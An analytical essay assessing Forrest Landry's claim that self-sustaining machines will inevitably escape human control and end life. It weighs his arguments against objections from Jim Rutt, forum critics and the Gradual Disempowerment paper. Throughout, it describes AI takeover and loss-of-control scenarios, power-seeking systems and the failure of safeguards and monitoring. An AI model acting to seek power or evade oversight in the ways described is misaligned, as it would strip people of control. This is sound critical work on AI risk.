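Landry said in 2023 that he came to civilization design from two pessimistic assumptions, that technology is toxic and that people are predators. By predators, he meant a species that explores and then exploits, on a planet with limited room for either. He didn't expect human nature or the nature of technology to change, so building a lasting civilization from them seemed to him like building a skyscraper out of ice, which is brittle and melts in the sun.

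Landry spent several years trying to prove formally that no solution exists, but each attempt failed. He then tried to prove that one does exist, and says this worked. He still didn't know what the solution was, but knowing there was one gave him hope.

A proof like that is possible in principle. In a room of 367 people, at least two must share a birthday, and we can know this without knowing which two. But Landry would need definitions of "toxic", "predator" and "lasting civilization" as exact as the terms in the birthday proof. He named no publication for either proof and gave no steps for the second, so nobody can check them from what he said. His failure to prove the first is weak evidence for the second, since people often fail to prove true things. Even a sound proof would show only that success is possible. Landry told Accidental Gods in 2021 that a good future was realisable but going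 over the cliff was still the most likely outcome.

Whatever the proof is worth, his conclusion shows that "incompatible with life" is too strong a summary of his view of technology. He used almost those words in March 2023, but about the artificial substrates that machines need. About technology in general, he said in the same conversation that people can compensate for its toxicity. (He makes an exception for AGI, whose harm he thinks nobody could contain.)

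### Whether something toxic can heal

Even if all technology is toxic, it can help heal ecosystems, as it did on the island of South Georgia. Sealing and whaling ships had brought rats, which ate the eggs and chicks of native birds. Between 2011 and 2015, helicopters spread poisoned bait over the island. The poison killed some birds too, but by 2018 surveyors could find no rats, and native birds were returning to places they had lost. A literally toxic technology had repaired damage done by earlier technology, and it worked because the dose was limited and the work ended.

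So Landry can hold that every tool does some harm and that some tools do more good than harm, as doctors believe of chemotherapy. This makes "toxic" a much milder word than it first appears, because people can't decide whether to use a tool just by knowing it is toxic. They would have to add up the harm from making, running and discarding it, and compare that with what it repairs.

Some technology, like composting, may not fit even the milder claim. Farmers in the Valley of Mexico built chinampas, garden beds in shallow lakes, and kept them fertile with silt from the surrounding canals. The beds produced food and soil and supported a stable local ecology, though they changed the lake and probably harmed some creatures. Landry's remedy requires people to build more things like chinampas and to recognize when they have done so, but it doesn't require all technology to be toxic.

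## From displacement by technology to the claim about AGI

Landry thinks people can usually limit the harm technology does, but he makes an exception for AGI. On The Jim Rutt Show in March 2023, he called it "the final ecological hazard" because he expects it to end every ecosystem permanently. He considers this far worse than the collapse of civilisation, after which people might rebuild and do better.

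Landry argues partly by analogy. People took over the living world because animals and plants had no defence against human tools, and he expects machines to displace people for the same reason. He calls the mechanism substrate-needs convergence. The substrate is the hardware and the factories and physical conditions it depends on. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction by supporters of the theory, applies the theory only to machine systems that can sustain themselves, and concludes that the only safe course is not to build them.

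### How substrate-needs convergence works

The process starts with maintenance. Parts corrode, and engineers who are tired of replacing them look for parts that last longer or do more. Landry says the hardware changes in the same direction whether the machine or its owners want the improvement.

Designs that last and spread then become more common. Rutt asked Landry to imagine 10,000 early AGIs in 2050, only a few of which tend to expand, and suggested that those few would dominate by 2100. Landry agreed that this was his argument. If ten of them doubled in number every three years and the rest stayed constant, they would number about a million by 2100, and the others would make up about 1% of the total.

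Landry argues that competition takes people out of production. He assumed that OpenAI automated more of its own tools with each new model and expected chipmakers to do the same. Nobody will pay to learn a job that a machine does more cheaply. He thinks even the owners will eventually lose control, because a ruler who fears being overthrown won't teach an heir how the machinery works. By then the machines could be running their own mines and factories, and he says they could do it with a tenth of human intelligence.

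Landry believes the conditions that suit machines exclude life. Chip factories keep out dust, moisture and, as far as possible, people. He told The Jim Rutt Show that making machine parts takes temperatures above 500°C, and often around 1,500°C, while computers run best somewhere cold, dry and sterile. Living things need water and mild temperatures, so he thinks any change machines make to suit themselves will harm life.

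Landry argues that people cannot block such changes forever by staying in charge of design, because every safeguard eventually lets some through. Each one makes machines a little better at lasting and spreading, and these gains add up because competition preserves them. He expects people to hand over power within two or three generations, too slowly for anyone to notice, and the worst ecological damage to follow over hundreds of years.

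### How it differs from instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence, the better-known argument that AI could be dangerous, is that a system might seek power whatever its goal. For example, a system told to make paperclips would make more of them if it had more money, more computers and nobody able to switch it off. Landry thinks this could happen within a decade or two, but his own argument does not require machines to seek power or plan anything.

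Giving a power-seeking system better goals would help a great deal, but Landry's supporters think it wouldn't be enough. Will Petillo explains why in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024). An AI that runs much of the world would have a vast number of changing parts, and parts that promote their own growth could spread even if the whole system started out friendly. Petillo compares these parts to cancer cells that escape the immune system. He leaves open whether an AI would be better or worse than a body at stopping them, which matters a lot because most people's immune systems hold cancer off for decades.

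Landry thinks the two dangers make each other worse, because the slow process would keep the conditions for a sudden takeover in place indefinitely. He therefore asked Rutt whether the risk "over, say, the next millennia" could be anything less than 99.99%. The question was rhetorical and not based on a calculation, and by "millennia" he may have meant one thousand years or several.

The figure is less extreme than it sounds. If the chance of disaster is the same every year, call it *p*, then a 99.99% risk over a thousand years means that

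(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.0001, so *p* ≈ 0.009,

or slightly under 1% a year. But everything depends on the chance staying the same. If it began at that level and halved every fifty years as safeguards improved, the risk over the whole thousand years would be about 49%. So it isn't enough for Landry to say that everything fails eventually. He has to show that safeguards can't keep improving faster than selection wears them down.

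The severity of one failure also matters. In the conversation with Rutt, leaks cause damage by accumulating, which gives people time to find and fix some of them. Roman Yen's summary of Landry's work, *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI long term safety*, makes the much stronger claim that a single momentary pinhole would be fatal, because machines would multiply through it. But multiplication alone doesn't make a breach fatal, since people eradicated the rats that had multiplied on South Georgia.

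### Are people to machines as animals are to people?

People design AI systems, decide what they learn, and test them before release, whereas animals had no such control over early humans. Domestic animals are a closer comparison, because people have bred them for their own purposes and managed them for thousands of years. Landry could answer that many domestic animals turn feral when they no longer depend on people, and that he worries about machines reaching the same point.

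People didn't displace every animal. They bred more cattle and chickens because these animals were useful. Yen's summary argues that people would have no such value to self-sufficient machines, which would do physical and mental work better and reproduce in their own way. But people now protect whales without needing whale oil, so usefulness isn't the only reason to spare another species. A commenter whom the replies call Linda objected similarly that the summary shows machines wouldn't *need* people, but alignment researchers are trying to make them care anyway.

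The analogy understates the danger in one respect. Petillo points out that people would starve without nature, so they have a reason to stop wrecking it that self-sufficient machines would lack.

### What the wider critique contributes

Selection may explain why machines would spread, but not why their spread would end life. Grasses have spread over much of the Earth without killing everything else. Landry's conclusion also requires the premise that what machines need is toxic to life, which comes from his view of technology. Petillo lists this premise separately, calls it apparently uncontroversial, and supports it with two examples: the deadly conditions of chipmaking and the harm that industry has already done to nature.

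The chip factory is a poor example because its heat and poisonous gases stay inside sealed equipment. People work in the clean room, where the air is usually about 21°C, and their suits protect the chips from their skin and hair. The inside of a potter's kiln is also deadly, but people have lived beside kilns for thousands of years. Yen's summary adds that machines would do better without oxygen because it causes rust. But painting a machine takes far fewer resources than removing about a thousand trillion tonnes of oxygen from the atmosphere, and selection generally favours the solution that uses less.

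Rutt also doubted the ecological part. He said that farming does most of the damage to nature, and guessed that the world's chip factories would fit into a hundred square miles and its data centres into a thousand, which together is about 0.002% of the Earth's land. Landry replied that pollution spreads far beyond a factory, that chips also require mining and exotic chemicals, and that machines would eventually create their own demand for more machines.

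Rutt's figures were guesses, but growth matters more than their accuracy. If 1,100 square miles doubled every five years, it would cover all the land on Earth after about sixteen doublings, or eighty years. Nobody expects the growth to go that far, but Landry is right that a small footprint now doesn't guarantee a small one later.

Landry overstated the same point when discussing energy. He said that if energy use keeps growing as it has for the past thousand years, waste heat will make the Earth's surface hotter than the Sun's well within 400 years. That would require people to release about 1.6 billion times as much power as they do now. Even at 2.3% growth a year, much faster than the average over the past millennium, this would take about 930 years. The oceans would boil in roughly 400, however, which is enough to support his broader point. Rutt answered that such growth has to stop,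 and suggested limiting everyone to about 4,000 watts, which he said was roughly the level in Portugal.

Blaming the substrate has a deeper problem. Yen's summary says that even an AGI running on carbon-based chips would compete with people for resources, just as people outcompeted chimpanzees despite being so similar to them. If different chemistry leads to poisoning and similar chemistry leads to competition, the chemistry doesn't decide the outcome. A reply to Linda says instead that two kinds of agent can stay aligned only as far as they share a metabolism. But foxes eat rabbits even though their metabolisms are very similar, so a similar metabolism isn't enough for alignment.

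Competition for land and sunlight would be a better basis for Landry's conclusion. A field of solar panels can shade out a meadow without poisoning anything, and machines that didn't need the meadow would have no practical reason to spare it. This argument keeps his idea of displacement but relies much less on the claim about toxicity.

### Why he thinks people could no longer choose

Landry's answer to other harmful technology is for people to choose differently, such as by using machines to restore ecosystems. He doesn't think this will work with AGI, because people would no longer be making the decisions. He told Rutt that machinery can't replace choice, which follows from his view that machines belong to the world of cause and effect. He expects the influence of both owners and the public to fall towards zero as machines control more of what happens.

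Rutt suggested that people could stay in charge by deciding each month roughly how much food and clothing they wanted and letting AI organise the production. Landry asked how they would know that the system was working for them rather than just appearing to. Rutt said they would have to watch it very carefully. Landry replied that whoever did the watching would gain power over everyone else. That is a real danger, but it's an old one in human politics, and auditors and courts partly limit it.

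Landry sees no remedy except never building AGI. He wants people to agree not to build it, and to separate business from government, as many countries separate church and state, so that profit has less influence on the decision.

But a ban is a safeguard too, and it would have to last just as long. If every safeguard eventually fails, some company or government will eventually break the ban. Landry's best reply is that a ban is easier to enforce while people still run the factories, since an illegal project could be shut down before its machines became self-sufficient. That's a good reason to prefer a ban, but anyone who gives it also concedes that an imperfect safeguard can be worth having.

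### Rutt's other objections

Rutt doubted that a machine without desires would try to preserve itself or grow. Landry answered that the first cell had no desires either, but the laws of nature required it to have certain abilities. Rutt objected that plenty of early cells probably couldn't reproduce. "They're not still here," Landry said, and Rutt saw the point. The exchange shows that selection can act on things without desires, as long as they are copied. Today people decide which AI models to copy, mostly by how useful they are, so selection for the machines' own needs would be weak until machines could make their own parts.

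Rutt then proposed banning self-modification and any growth not directed by humans. Landry thought this would seem to work in the short term. In the longer term, he said, machines would still affect their own future design through factories, markets and the people who maintain them, and nobody could find and close every such route. That is probably true, but machines can influence their design without controlling it. Cars have reshaped cities and created demand for more cars, but governments have made them much cleaner.

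Rutt also imagined a new religion that persuaded everyone to turn off the electricity in 2035. Landry accepted that this would stop the machines at that stage, but he compared people to a frog in slowly heating water, saying they would give up control too gradually to react. A shutdown could become unworkable long before machines could resist it, because hospitals and water systems also need electricity.

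Rutt pointed out that technology keeps displacing people and nature with or without AI, and Landry agreed. On his account, AGI isn't the origin of this displacement, but it would leave no one able to stop it.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Landry uses Rice's theorem to argue that engineers can't guarantee an AGI's safety. The theorem says that no single procedure can always tell, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Someone with a perfect safety checker could use it to tell whether any harmless program ever finishes, by adding an instruction to do something dangerous at the end and checking the new program. The new program would be unsafe only if the original finished. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a program will finish.

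The theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. In 2009, researchers proved that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, matched its specification. Landry went too far when he told Rutt that, in general, nobody could say whether an AI would be even 10% aligned over ten minutes. If the input is known and the number of steps is fixed, running an isolated copy of the program will give the answer.

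Rutt objected that engineers can't guarantee a bridge's safety either, but they can make it safe enough. Landry replied that they have good models of the forces on a bridge and nothing comparable for AI. Rutt suggested sending a model a million test questions, and Landry pointed out that its answers end up on the web and in the training data of later models, so the conditions of the test keep changing. These difficulties are serious, but they come from how little people understand AI and the world it acts in. Better research could reduce them, and Rice's theorem doesn't rule that out.

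According to Yen's summary, people can check some programs, but nobody can limit an AGI to writing only those. The summary defines an AGI as having no limits on its decisions, which makes the second claim true by definition. Linda replied that nobody has to build an AI like that.

### Criticism on the forums

Most of the forum criticism is about control. In the comments on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, one critic argued that small errors don't have to build up, because people already run complicated systems with very low failure rates. A supporter replied that a Boeing aircraft lost a door panel in flight despite the company's inspections and the tighter control that followed two earlier disasters. The example shows that safeguards can fail, but air travel as a whole has become much safer over the decades, and Landry needs to rule out that kind of improvement.

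Another commenter proposed a hundred layers of defence, each able to report when another failed. If each had an independent one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year, the chance of all of them failing that year would be 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But the failures may not be independent, because one wrong assumption in the design could get past every layer. Petillo's side also argued that more intelligent systems become more complex faster than anyone can control them. He admitted that he had not yet justified this claim, which he said depended on mathematics he didn't understand. The commenter suggested that a wise AI could stop making itself more complex, though a rival might then build one that kept going.

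Few critics have addressed the link to ecology. Apart from Rutt's, the fullest criticism came from an unnamed commenter on *The Control Problem*, an essay by Remmelt Ellen, who has done much to explain Landry's argument to AI safety researchers. The commenter found the ecological perspective valuable and the outcome plausible, but not inevitable, because machines could move elsewhere in the solar system or live in symbiosis with organisms. Ellen replied that they wouldn't all leave, any more than an invasive species in Australia would move to another island, and that the ones that stayed would be enough to end human civilisation.

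The commenter also asked why India still has cows that most Hindus refuse to eat, if evolution always defeats restraint. Ellen objected that examples from human society leave out essential parts of an argument about self-sufficient machines. Another commenter suggested that the custom has an economic basis, since a family with little land can let its cow graze on other people's. If so, the cows are weaker evidence of pure restraint. But Ellen's reply about Australia doesn't show that machines will take over every place they could use, and Landry needs that to conclude that *all* life will end.

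### The same worry without the ecology

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, reaches a related conclusion without claiming that machines are toxic. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, they have less reason to serve people, who could permanently lose their influence even if no machine seizes power.

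Kulveit and colleagues' argument is close to Landry's account of how competition removes people from production, and it's easier to defend because it doesn't depend on his metaphysics or his chemistry. But it doesn't fully support his conclusion, because people could lose all political influence on a planet that still had forests and whales. Kulveit and colleagues also treat the problem as one people might manage by measuring and protecting their influence, while Landry thinks it has no solution once AGI exists.

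### Are people leaving AI development?

Landry expects people to drop out of AI development as machines take over the work. That had not yet happened at Google DeepMind, which reported that about 88% of code changes still needed human input, according to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (October 2026).

Landry allowed two or three generations for his prediction to come true, so three years of evidence can't refute it. A count of code changes also doesn't show how much the people contributed to each one, so the count could stay high while their influence shrank. But software is one of the easier parts of the process to automate. Machines would also have to run the mines, power stations and chip factories before they could do without people, and until then people can still turn off the electricity.
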